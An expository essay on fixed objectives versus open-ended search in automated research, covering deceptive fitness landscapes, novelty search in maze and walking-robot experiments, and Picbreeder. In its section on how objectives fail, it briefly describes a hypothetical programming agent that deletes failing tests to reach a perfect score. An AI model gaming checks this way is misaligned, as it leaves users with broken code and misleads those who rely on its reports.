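# Fixed objectives versus open-ended search as drivers of discovery in automated research

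## How an objective can mislead a search

In automated research, a computer program proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to choose what to try next. Most such programs have an objective, which is a stated goal, usually with a score that measures how close an attempt comes to it. Some researchers in evolutionary computation, which breeds solutions by mutation and selection, argue that a fixed objective can keep a search from reaching its own goal. They cite cases such as a simulated maze, where robots reached the exit sooner when the program did not use their distance from it to select among them. These researchers favour open-ended search, which keeps producing new and interesting results without a fixed end point.

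People who use automated alignment researchers (AARs) now face this question in practice. An AAR is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Its users must decide how much of its work to specify in advance, and experimenters have already compared agents with assigned research directions to agents with none.

### Research as search

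The candidates in a search are all the things one might try on a problem, such as every program under a certain length or every recipe for training a model. The search scores one candidate, changes it, scores the result and continues from there. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, divides such an agent into a search policy, which picks the next candidate to work on, and a set of operators, which turn it into new candidates. An operator in an older program might flip a single bit, while current agents use a large language model to rewrite the candidate. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes this loop, in which a model edits something and an automatic checker scores the edit, as the core of both program-search systems and "AI scientist" agents.

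The simplest policy is hill-climbing, which makes a change and keeps it if the score goes up. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, describe the "steepest" version. The program starts from a random string of bits, scores every string that differs from it by one bit, moves to the best of them if that is an improvement, and repeats until no one-bit change helps. It has then reached either the global optimum, which is the best candidate, or a local optimum, which no small change improves even though better candidates exist. What counts as a small change depends on the operators, which are the kinds of change the program can make in one step. A program that flips single bits may get stuck at a candidate that a language model could improve by rewriting half a file at once.

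### Deception and stepping stones

A deceptive objective is one whose score leads the search away from the goal. Alignment researchers also use "deception" in a separate sense, for AI systems that mislead people. The usage here comes from Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), which calls a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. By that definition alone, every such failure counts as deception, so deception cannot explain why the search failed. Their book chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) gives a definition that one can check, in which a problem is deceptive if following the score upwards leads to local optima.

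Their explanation relies on stepping stones, which are intermediate results from which a later discovery can be reached, whether or not they resemble it. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and escaping begins with pushing them together. In the chapter, they add that humans bear little resemblance to their flatworm ancestors, so a breeder selecting flatworms for being human-like would have had very little basis for choosing among them. They also describe a two-legged robot learning to walk. If robots are scored by distance covered, the highest early scores go to those that fall over furthest, even though a long fall is not the start of a step.

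They conclude from this that, as a rule of thumb, the more ambitious the goal, the less its score helps at the start. The rule generalises from engineers' experience with scoring functions and a handful of experiments. It is plausible but unproven, and how far it holds for research done by AI is an empirical question.

David Goldberg introduced the term "deception" in 1987, with a narrower meaning, for genetic algorithms. These algorithms keep a population of bit strings and produce new ones by mutation and by crossover, which swaps segments between two parents. According to the theory of the time, crossover works by assembling short, high-scoring patterns, called building blocks, into longer ones. Goldberg called a problem deceptive when the blocks that fix only a few bits did not combine into the best string. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) describes the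 extreme case, in which the small blocks with the highest average scores all match the exact complement of the best string. Goldberg's definition depends on averages that can be computed from the scoring function without running a search, whereas Lehman and Stanley's depends on where a search ends up.

### A trap in four bits

A four-bit string is enough to show both kinds. Let 1111 score 4, and let every other string score 3 minus its number of ones. The goal is 1111, which has the highest score, so the score measures the right thing. Steepest hill-climbing behaves as follows from the 16 possible starting strings.

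| Ones in the starting string | Number of such strings | Score | Best one-bit change | The climb ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | none | 0000 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | remove the one | 0000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | remove a one | 0000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | add the missing one | 1111 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | none | 1111 |

The string 0110, for example, scores 1. Adding a one lowers the score to 0 and removing a one raises it to 2, so the climber removes both ones, one at a time, and stops at 0000, which scores 3. Any one-bit change from there lowers the score by one point. Five starting strings lead to 1111, and the other eleven lead to 0000. The strings with three ones are the stepping stones to the goal, 1111, but they have the lowest score.

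Goldberg's averages also favor zeros, even though the string of all ones scores highest. Strings that begin with 0 score 1.5 on average, and strings that begin with 1 score 1.125. With two bits fixed, 00 averages 2 and 11 averages 1.25. With three, 000 averages 2.5 and 111 averages 2.

Suppose five of these blocks are placed in a row and their scores are added. The blocks do not affect one another, so the chance that a single climb solves all five is (5/16)⁵, about 0.3%, or one climb in 336. Restarting a few hundred times can still solve all five, but ten blocks take about 113,000 climbs on average, which makes restarting impractical.

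Other methods do better on the same score. Qiao and Gallagher (2024), in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)*, studied rows of *m* trap blocks with *k* bits each. A program that keeps one string and flips each bit with a small probability must flip a whole block at once to escape from 0000. In the five-block example, the chance of this is one in 160,000 per attempt. Their upper bound on this program's running time grows as ln(*m*)·(*mk*)^*k*. The bound is only *m*³·2^*k* for a program that keeps a population and copies whole blocks from one string to another whenever the copy raises the score. The five-block example shows why. Among 80 random 20-bit strings, there is about a 97% chance that all five blocks are already solved, each in at least one string, so the program only has to copy the solved blocks into a single string.

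But somebody has to tell the program where the blocks begin and end. When Qiao and Gallagher gave it a wrong division in an example with three-bit blocks, it overwrote a solved block with zeros because this brought an immediate gain in the neighboring block. The trap therefore shows that a deceptive score defeats searches that take small steps without knowledge of the problem's structure, not every search that uses the score. On a new research problem, that knowledge is often missing.

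### How common is deception?

Specialists in the early 1990s disagreed about how much deception mattered. Das and Whitley (1991) stated one view in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. Lehman and Stanley list Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, and Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues as researchers who thought the field overemphasized deception.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from a function designed to be easy. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) used 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earned points only when all eight of its bits were ones, with further points for completed pairs of blocks, completed halves and the whole string. No short pattern in this function leads a search away from the optimum. The genetic algorithm found the optimum in 590 generations on average,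 but hill-climbing never found it in 50 runs of 256,000 evaluations each, and its best score was 38% of the maximum. Seven correct bits in a block earn no more than none, so a hill-climber that accepts only improvements gets stuck. One that also accepts changes that leave the score the same does much better, because it can keep altering bits until it completes a block.

Mitchell and her colleagues then removed the rewards for pairs and halves. They expected the search to slow down, but it sped up, to 427 generations. With the rewards in place, a string that completed a pair scored so far above the rest that its copies took over the population, spreading its useless bits and eliminating partly completed versions of other blocks. This is a problem for the idea of curing deception by rewarding stepping stones, because even correct ones can narrow a search too early when the reward is too large.

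A year later, Forrest and Mitchell made the general case that some deceptive problems are easy, for instance when the deception is slight, and that some problems without deception are hard. Goldberg had suspected that deception explained why genetic algorithms did surprisingly badly on one family of functions. Forrest and Mitchell examined those functions and found that the main cause was overlap, meaning that too many terms of the function depended on the same few bits. When they spread the terms over 128 bits instead of 32, hill-climbing succeeded in 20 out of 20 runs instead of none. They also pointed out that deception depends on how a problem is represented, not on the problem itself. If a single move could flip a whole block of the trap, 0000 would be one step from the goal. They conceded that finding such a representation is usually intractable in practice.

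The disagreement was partly about definitions. Under the definition that Forrest and Mitchell took from Whitley, a problem contains deception if, anywhere in it, the best short pattern disagrees with the best longer pattern that covers the same bits. This condition is so easy to meet that "every hard problem contains some deception" and "many deceptive problems are easy" can both be true. The substantive disagreement is over problems like the Royal Road, which are hard for a hill climber but not deceptive. Here the sceptics have the stronger case, because such problems show that deception is only one of several reasons why searches fail.

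A more useful question is how well the score tracks the distance to the goal. Jones and Forrest proposed measuring this in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, and report that the measure correctly separates easy deceptive problems from hard non-deceptive ones. For the four-bit trap, the correlation between score and distance from 1111 is about +0.34, so the score tends to improve as the string gets further from the goal. But a researcher with an open problem can't compute this correlation, because it requires knowing where the goal is.

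The value of a near miss also matters. Forrest and Mitchell objected that definitions of deception focus on the single best answer, when many users would be content with a good one. The average climb on the five-block trap ends with 16.6 points out of 20, which is a decent result if the goal is a high score. But if the goal is a proof or a working cure, a result that scores 83% may be useless.

The search policy may not yet be the main obstacle for AI research agents. *AIRA_2* cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues in which more advanced search algorithms did not significantly beat greedy ones when the agent's operators were fixed prompts. Either the tasks held few traps for a greedy search, or the operators were too weak for a better policy to help. *AIRA_2* favors the second explanation.

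### What an objective is for, and how it fails

Researchers can use an objective to choose a problem, to decide what to try next, and to test whether a finished candidate is acceptable. One score often serves all three purposes, so it is easy to forget that they can be separated. In the maze experiment, the program used novelty to decide what to try next, but the experimenters still chose the maze and checked whether a robot had reached the exit. An argument against using an objective to guide a search is therefore not an argument against using it as an acceptance test.

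An objective can fail as a guide for the search or as a test for accepting results. Deception is a failure of the first kind, in which the top-scoring candidate is the one people want but the search doesn't reach it. The remedy is to guide the search by something else, or to search more widely, without changing the test for accepting results.

Reward hacking is raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Suppose a programming agent is told to make all tests pass and deletes the ones that fail. It gets the highest possible score without fixing the code. A stronger search makes this problem worse because it is better at finding such shortcuts. The walking robot that falls a long way is a borderline case between reward hacking and a local optimum. If the robot has plenty of time, walking covers more ground than falling, so the fall is only a local optimum. If the trial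 lasts one second, falling may earn the highest possible score, and then the fault is in the score.

The remaining failure is a wrong goal. The score measures what its designers intended and the search maximises it without exploiting loopholes, but the result does not matter much, perhaps because the designers chose a problem that was easy to score over one that was important. Guiding the search better or tightening the test does not help, so somebody has to choose another problem.

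### What "open-ended" means

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer sees the products in order and tries to predict later ones. ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t*.

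- Novel: for any product *T* still to come there is a later one, *T*′, that is harder to predict from the same history, so that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnable: seeing more of the history makes any given product easier to predict, so that E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, nothing more surprises them. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. A research laboratory, as seen by a student elsewhere, meets both criteria, because its later papers keep surprising the student and reading the earlier ones helps the student anticipate them.

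Under this definition, a system with a fixed objective can be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that trained by playing against itself, as open-ended for human players, who kept meeting new strategies and could learn from them. AlphaGo's one aim, to win, never changed, but it kept producing new strategies because its opponent improved as fast as it did. They add that its range was narrow and that such systems can stop producing anything new. The novelty of AdA, an agent trained on billions of task variants in a simulated world, began to plateau after about a month.

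The definition accounts for whether the products are worth having only through the observer's choice of what to predict. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics, an open-ended system may go deep into obscure theorems. They say that directing such a system towards a chosen objective while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

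## Robots in a maze: rewarding novelty instead of progress

The most direct remedy for a deceptive score is to stop using it to guide the search. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) does this with novelty search, an algorithm that rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how close they come to the goal. The program checks for the goal only to decide when to stop.

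### How novelty search works

The experimenter first chooses a behaviour description, the set of features the program compares to determine whether two candidates behave differently. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's position when its time ran out. Two robots that end in the same corner therefore count as the same, even if they took different routes and have different control programs.

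The program compares each new candidate with the current population and with an archive, a store of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared. It finds the *k* nearest of these and averages their distances from the newcomer:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) · [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μ_*k*)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour of *x*, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. The experimenter finds a suitable *k* by trial. If ρ(*x*) exceeds a threshold, the candidate enters the archive. The program then breeds from the candidates with the highest novelty, just as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm breeds from those with the highest score.

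Suppose the archive holds the end points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), *k* is 2, and robots are compared only with the archive. A robot that ends at (1,1) is one unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.0. A robot that ends at (6,8) is about 9.2 units from (0,1) and 9.4 from (1,0), so its novelty is about 9.3. If the exit is at (2,2), the first robot scores better on distance to the exit, but novelty search ranks the second robot higher.

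With a threshold of 3, only the second robot enters the archive, and the reward for visiting its part of the maze then wears off. The next robot to end nearby, at (6,7), scores about 4.7, because one of its two nearest neighbours is now a single unit away. If it enters the archive too, a third robot at (7,8) scores only about 1.2. (The example uses plain distance, whereas the main maze experiments used squared distance.)

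Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for novelty doesn't require trying every control program, because a maze has a limited number of end points and many different programs lead to each one. They also expect the search to find behaviors in a useful order. The first robots drive into a wall and stop, and the search rewards those that hit a different wall. Once robots have found a few ways to crash, they can earn a reward only by going longer without hitting a wall.

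### The maze experiments

In their 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley tested the idea by changing only the reward. Their simulated robot has six rangefinders that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four sensors that together act as a compass pointing to the exit. A neural network turns these readings into movement. An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves the networks, starting with small ones and adding nodes and connections over the generations.

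They drew two mazes, one medium and one hard, and ran NEAT 40 times on each maze under each of three reward schemes. The first rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, measured in a straight line. The second rewarded novelty. The third assigned rewards at random, to test whether novelty search was just random search. A run succeeded when a robot finished within five units of the exit. They also removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could leave it, and ran the first two schemes 100 times each in this version.

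| | Reward for novelty | Reward for closeness to the exit | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, rewarding closeness to the exit led to a solution in every run, compared with about half the runs for random rewards, but it took three times as many evaluations as rewarding novelty (an evaluation is one robot's attempt at the maze). On the hard maze, it did no better than random rewards, because a robot has to pass through places that score much worse than the dead ends to get round the walls. NEAT already protects variety among its networks by making similar ones share their reward, but this didn't help. NEAT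 had the same settings throughout, so the reward must account for the difference between 3 successes with closeness and 39 with novelty.

Under all three schemes, every robot carried a compass that pointed to the exit. The experiment therefore shows only that the program could choose which robots to breed from without using the goal. It didn't test whether the robots could manage without the compass.

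Removing the maze's outer walls eliminated the advantage of rewarding novelty. Robots could now earn a reward by wandering into the empty space in a slightly different direction from their predecessors, which did not help them through the maze. Rewarding novelty succeeded 5 times out of 100 and rewarding progress succeeded twice, which is not a significant difference. Since both methods usually failed, the open maze gives no reason to go back to rewarding progress.

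Lehman and Stanley say they wanted a test with a deceptive score, so they drew mazes with dead ends that lead towards the exit. The hard maze therefore shows how large the effect can be, but not how often a researcher should expect it. They addressed this in a book chapter by testing 360 randomly generated mazes. A computer split an empty area with a wall, left one hole in the wall, repeated this inside each part, and placed the start and exit at random. The robots this time ran small evolved programs instead of neural networks, and each reward scheme had ten runs on every maze.

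In that experiment, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either alternative and scaled better to harder mazes. But all three schemes did worse as the shortest route to the exit got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes where that route was longer than 80 squares.

Using random mazes addresses the objection that the mazes were hand-picked, but the score is still the straight-line distance to the exit, as in the hand-drawn mazes, and it ignores walls. A score that measured the remaining distance along the corridors would not reward a robot for entering a dead end. However, computing that score requires a map, and a researcher working on an open problem has no equivalent. The results are best read as showing that novelty beat a natural but naive score. Lehman and Stanley claim little more than that. They write that novelty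 search is "not a panacea" and warn readers against concluding that it is better than search with an objective.

### A robot that learns to walk

The second experiment in the 2011 paper used a harder task, in which a two-legged robot that tends to fall over had to travel as far as possible in 15 simulated seconds. Lehman and Stanley gave the robot six degrees of freedom in its hips and knees and only two sensors, which detect whether each foot is touching the ground. They left out the help that other researchers usually build in, such as symmetry or a rhythm. One scheme rewarded the square of the distance travelled. The other rewarded novel behaviour, where behaviour meant the position of the robot's centre of mass at every second of the attempt.

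In 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the distance reward. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance reward travelled 6.8 metres. Only three of the 50 distance runs produced a robot that passed four metres. 80% of the novelty runs produced a robot with a repeating, step-like gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

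The walking experiment is better evidence than the hand-drawn mazes in one respect, because nobody designed walking to be deceptive. It is weaker in another, because it changed both the kind of reward and the amount of information behind it. In the mazes, both schemes used only the end point, but here novelty search used a second-by-second record and the distance reward used one number. Lehman and Stanley reasonably argue that a score built from the fuller record would have favoured a particular style of walking. The results for novelty search also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, so a single run could easily do worse than the average run with the distance reward.

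### How much the behaviour description contributes

Whoever chose to describe a maze robot's behavior by its end position already knew what mattered, and simplified the problem before the search began. Success in a maze means being in a certain place, and the description records only where the robot ends up, leaving out details such as its speed, route and number of collisions.

In one test on the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit and rewarded robots for reaching distances that earlier ones had not. The program solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when it tried to reduce that distance and 39 when it looked for new end positions. Part of the gain came from no longer rewarding progress. A larger part came from using the full end position, which can distinguish two robots at the same distance from the exit but on different sides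 of a wall.

Other changes did little harm. When they laid a grid over the maze and treated all end points in a square as identical, most grids made hardly any difference. Even the worst grid, with only 16 squares, needed about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times the usual number. They also tried a much more detailed description, recording the robot's position 200 times per attempt for a total of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently and without significant delay. They concluded that the length of a description is not enough to predict failure.

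Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, found that novelty search can perform much worse when the description it uses to compare candidates includes irrelevant information. They first built an artificial task in which a candidate consists of four points on a grid of about 100 by 100 cells. All four start in one corner, and the candidate succeeds when the first point reaches the opposite corner, so the other three are irrelevant. When the description contained only the first point, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. With two irrelevant points added, 21 of 70 runs had still not succeeded after two million evaluations, and with all three added, 29 had not.

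They then halved the number of behaviours in two ways. One version folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so each cell counted as the same as its mirror image, which is equally far from the goal. The average number of evaluations fell to 27,427. The other version folded the grid along the opposite diagonal, which left just as many behaviours but made the goal count as the same as the starting corner. Cells near the goal therefore counted as no more novel than cells near the start, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

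Besides the size of the space, it therefore also matters whether candidates that the description treats as equal are about equally likely to have descendants that reach a given score. Kistemaker and Whiteson call this likelihood descendant fitness probability. It makes the idea of a stepping stone more precise, but it doesn't help in choosing a description, because anyone who could calculate it for a real problem would already know the answer.

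Their work also suggests why a 400-number description did no harm. In the hard maze, a robot's position during an attempt correlates closely with its final position, so the additional numbers add few new kinds of behaviour. In the medium maze the correlation is weaker, and a description with eight positions did worse than one with the end point alone. In a third, star-shaped maze, the longer description worked much better, contrary to their prediction. They suspect that robots stuck in its narrow corridors ended up in nearly the same places but had quite different prospects, though they call the result puzzling.

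Kistemaker and Whiteson call it an "irony" that novelty search, which is designed to work without a score, relies on knowledge so closely tied to one. *Agent Spaces* (2021) similarly objects that what novelty search explores depends on the beliefs of the person who set it up. Still, novelty search requires less knowledge than a good score does. To reward the right stepping stones, a designer has to know which features matter and which way to push them. For novelty search, as Kistemaker and Whiteson point out, the designer only needs to know which features matter. In a maze experiment, the designer has to know that location is important, but not that the robot must first move away from the exit.

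Outside mazes, it can be hard to define how behaviours differ. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls describing behaviour the most challenging part of the method. A program that proposes experiments has no obvious counterpart to a robot's end position. Two experiments could be compared by their wording, methods or results, and each choice would steer the search in a different direction. In evolutionary search guided by language models, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer* (2026) found that the novelty of candidates did not predict better results, whereas frequent small improvements did. The study did not test novelty search, but its finding is a reason not to assume that any measure of difference will work.

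### How large a space can it cover?

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* that, in the long run, novelty search comes to behave like uniform random search over behaviours. Sampling behaviours uniformly is difficult because a program can pick a neural network at random but can't produce a network that takes the robot to a randomly chosen end point. Most changes to a network may send the robot to the same few corners of the maze. Novelty search corrects for this by rewarding the behaviours the population has produced least often.

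The theory also indicates that the method should stop working when the description of behaviour has many features, or a feature with no upper limit. Suppose success means landing in the right tenth of the range of every feature. With two independent features, such as the coordinates of an end point, one behaviour in 100 succeeds. With ten, one in ten billion does. If a feature has no upper limit, the share of successful behaviours shrinks towards zero, which is roughly what happened when the maze lost its outer walls. This arithmetic is idealised and leaves out the order in which behaviours turn up. If simple ones come first, as Lehman and Stanley argue, a search could still be much faster than the odds suggest.

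In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) think that a method with an archive should be able to beat uniform random search in some ways, because it can use its record of where it has been. They demonstrate this on an unbounded plane. A program that picks parents at random from the whole archive slows down as the archive grows, because most parents lie in the interior and their offspring land close to existing points. Picking parents from recent additions is much more efficient, but favouring them too strongly leaves gaps. These examples don't refute the claim about novelty search, because the program moves points around the space directly, and a robot breeder can't do that with behaviours. They do support the advice to ask, before starting, how many dimensions the space has and whether any of them is unbounded.

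Evidence from a larger task supports this. In 2011, Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness, the usual score, on a problem with many more possible solutions than the earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to have similar trouble in pattern classification, where no walls or laws of physics limit what a candidate can do.

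### Limiting or mixing the reward

One way to restrict the search again is minimal-criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2010. A candidate that fails some basic requirement gets a novelty of zero, and all others compete on novelty as before. In the open maze, a robot could be required to end inside the original boundary. Lehman and Stanley compare this with natural evolution, in which organisms live in vastly different ways but all have to reproduce. According to Kistemaker and Whiteson, Lehman and Stanley showed that the method can speed up the search by using knowledge of the task to shrink the space of behaviours.

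A minimal criterion demands much less than an objective, because it rules out some places without specifying a destination. But somebody who understands the task has to set it, and it has to be easy enough for some early candidates to meet. If none do, every candidate scores zero and the program has no basis for selecting among them. A criterion that is too strict could also exclude the stepping stones that novelty search was meant to preserve.

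The other repair is to bring the score back and mix it with novelty. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining the two, gives the formula that Cuccu and Gomez used:

mixed score = (1 − *w*) · fitness + *w* · novelty

The best results came with *w* between 0.4 and 0.9, where 0 is ordinary search and 1 is pure novelty search. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats the mixture as a separate method, novelty-augmented optimisation, which looks for one solution that does well on both novelty and the objective, while pure novelty search aims to collect novel solutions. Researchers still use pure novelty search when they want variety. For example, *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses the same average distance, archive and threshold to generate a varied set of landscapes.

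Mixing novelty with the score also helps after a robot has reached the exit. Novelty search does not reward making the robot faster or more precise, so Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its best results with an ordinary search. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, novelty alone produced a solution soonest, but novelty combined with the score produced more precise ones.

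## Pictures that could not be bred on purpose, and the extension to science

Novelty search replaces the goal with a formula that measures difference. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, used people's preferences instead of a formula. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more, and the site bred 15 new ones from those. Visitors could publish a picture after as many rounds as they liked, and others could then branch from it, which meant continuing to breed from that picture. The site as a whole had no target, though individual users sometimes did.

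A small neural network draws each picture. It takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and returns the brightness (and, in some networks, the colour) of that point, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Each node computes a simple function, such as a sine wave, which produces repetition, or a bell curve, which produces symmetry because it is the same on both sides of its middle. If a bell curve is near the start of the network, whatever later nodes build on it tends to be symmetrical too. The breeding algorithm was a version of NEAT, which also evolved the maze robots.

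Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace one well-known picture, the Skull, back through 74 generations. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who picked them were not looking for a skull. Newcomers who choose whatever appeals to them often find a good picture within 10 to 30 generations, usually by branching from someone else's, while those who want a particular image, such as a flower or a butterfly, tend to leave frustrated.

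### Six pictures become targets

Woolley and Stanley took six pictures that users had already bred and made each one the target of an automated search with the same software. A formula now did the choosing. It compared a candidate with the target at each of 128 × 128 points, and also compared the changes in brightness between neighbouring points. A difference of size δ on one of these features cost 1 − e^(−5δ), and the score was

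score = 1 − (average cost)²

A run succeeded if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1. To check that this score could guide a search, they first supplied the correct wiring for the simplest picture and left only five connection weights to find. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

In the main experiment, the search also had to find the wiring. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

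| Target | Generations to breed the original | Runs that copied it | Average generations to a copy | Original network (functions, connections) | Average copy (functions, connections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 6, 5 | 19.5, 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7, 7 | 20.3, 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 10, 16 | 18, 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 9, 12 | – |
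| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 25, 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 23, 57 | – |

A failed run tested up to 4.5 million pictures, while the 74 generations behind the Skull contain only 1,110. That comparison is too favorable to Picbreeder, because it counts only the lineage that ended in the Skull. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a record of 9,758 published pictures and reports that users bred for slightly more than 20 generations per session on average. This comes to roughly three million pictures for the whole site, leaving out sessions that ended without a publication, which is still fewer than a single failed run could test.

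Woolley and Stanley report that the successful copies also needed larger networks than the originals: two to four times the size for Simple and Crescent, and 1.5 to 1.8 times for the only copy of the Eye. They attribute this to the score, which rewards any small patch that brings part of the picture closer to the target. Each patch needs a slightly larger network, so the search assembles the picture piece by piece instead of finding the pattern that organises it.

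Network size does not explain every failure. Warp took only five generations to breed and has a smaller network than the Eye, yet no run reproduced it. In the failed Butterfly and Skull runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrate, the best networks had 22 to 34 connections, compared with 75 and 57 in the originals. Those runs seem to have stalled because their networks had too little structure.

### Would a better measure of likeness have helped?

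Woolley and Stanley conclude that a better formula for likeness would not necessarily have helped, because a more accurate description of the goal can make a score more deceptive. A single user bred the Eye in 12 generations, and the pictures that user chose in the first seven or so look nothing like an eye. A stricter measure of likeness would have scored them even lower. In the one run that copied the Eye, the intermediate pictures did resemble the target, and the run took 4,840 generations.

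This is a good argument against any measure of visual likeness. Some other measure, such as one that rewarded symmetry first, might have worked, but someone would have had to know in advance that symmetry comes first.

A search for a fixed target can do better, however, if it keeps a varied stock of candidates along the way. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the challenge of recreating pictures that users had bred. They used quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour. Although the target was still a fixed picture, these algorithms "far" outperformed the plain search for likeness.

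Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can also copy the Skull. It repeatedly adjusts all the network's weights at once to reduce the error slightly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to make copies of the Skull, the Butterfly and a picture of an apple that look identical to the originals. They first had to convert the Skull's sparse, irregular network into a dense one with regular layers, because all three of their attempts on the original wiring got stuck in local optima. As with the four-bit trap, whether following a score leads to the goal depends on which moves the search can make.

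### Hindsight and taste

Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after Picbreeder users had found them. Another striking picture would have done just as well as the Skull. A search for anything striking can succeed in thousands of ways, but a search for the Skull has to hit one picture, so it would be harder even if its score were never deceptive.

They partly concede this, saying that even a person would find it "virtually impossible" to breed the Skull again from scratch. They take this to show that Picbreeder's successes do not come from people's special insight into the space of pictures. But it also means that removing the formula is not enough to find the Skull again. In the hard maze, novelty search reached the exit that score-guided search had missed. This experiment has no comparable result because it did not include a search without a target.

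They answer that repeating a result is the wrong test. Natural evolution has never produced the same organism in two separate lineages, they argue, and Picbreeder should be judged by its steady supply of interesting pictures. That standard is fair for a collection of pictures, but it offers little to somebody who needs something specific, such as a treatment for a given disease.

The experiment is also less well controlled than the maze comparison, in which only the reward changed. Here a formula replaced human selectors at the same time as a target replaced free choice. The human selectors had no common goal, but they could use their judgement to recognise a promising shape, drop an unpromising idea, or notice that an egg had started to look like a teapot. Separating the effects of the two changes would require people to breed towards an assigned picture, and the closest evidence to that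 is the reports of frustrated users.

Later work suggests that the selectors matter a good deal. In *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, Woolley (2012) let a person pick interesting robots in a deceptive maze and used novelty search to generate new ones from those picks. The combination solved the maze significantly faster than novelty search alone, and with simpler networks.

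Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and had AI models that can read images choose the pictures instead of people, again with no target. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions. The models tended to publish dozens of minor variations on one shape, such as a fox or a fishbone. On a measure of visual variety, the human archive scored 0.681, the models 0.614 in the default setting, and random choices 0.612. Assigning the models up to 1,000 different personalities raised their score to 0.665, but uninterpretable noise then made up 10–20% of the pictures. So removing the goal is not enough by itself, because the results of a search without one depend on who or what is choosing.

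### What the networks look like inside

The oversized copies also raised the question of whether a result reached by aiming at it is as useful afterwards as the same result reached through open-ended search. Kumar and colleagues could examine this directly because the output of any node in these networks, like the final output, can be drawn as a picture.

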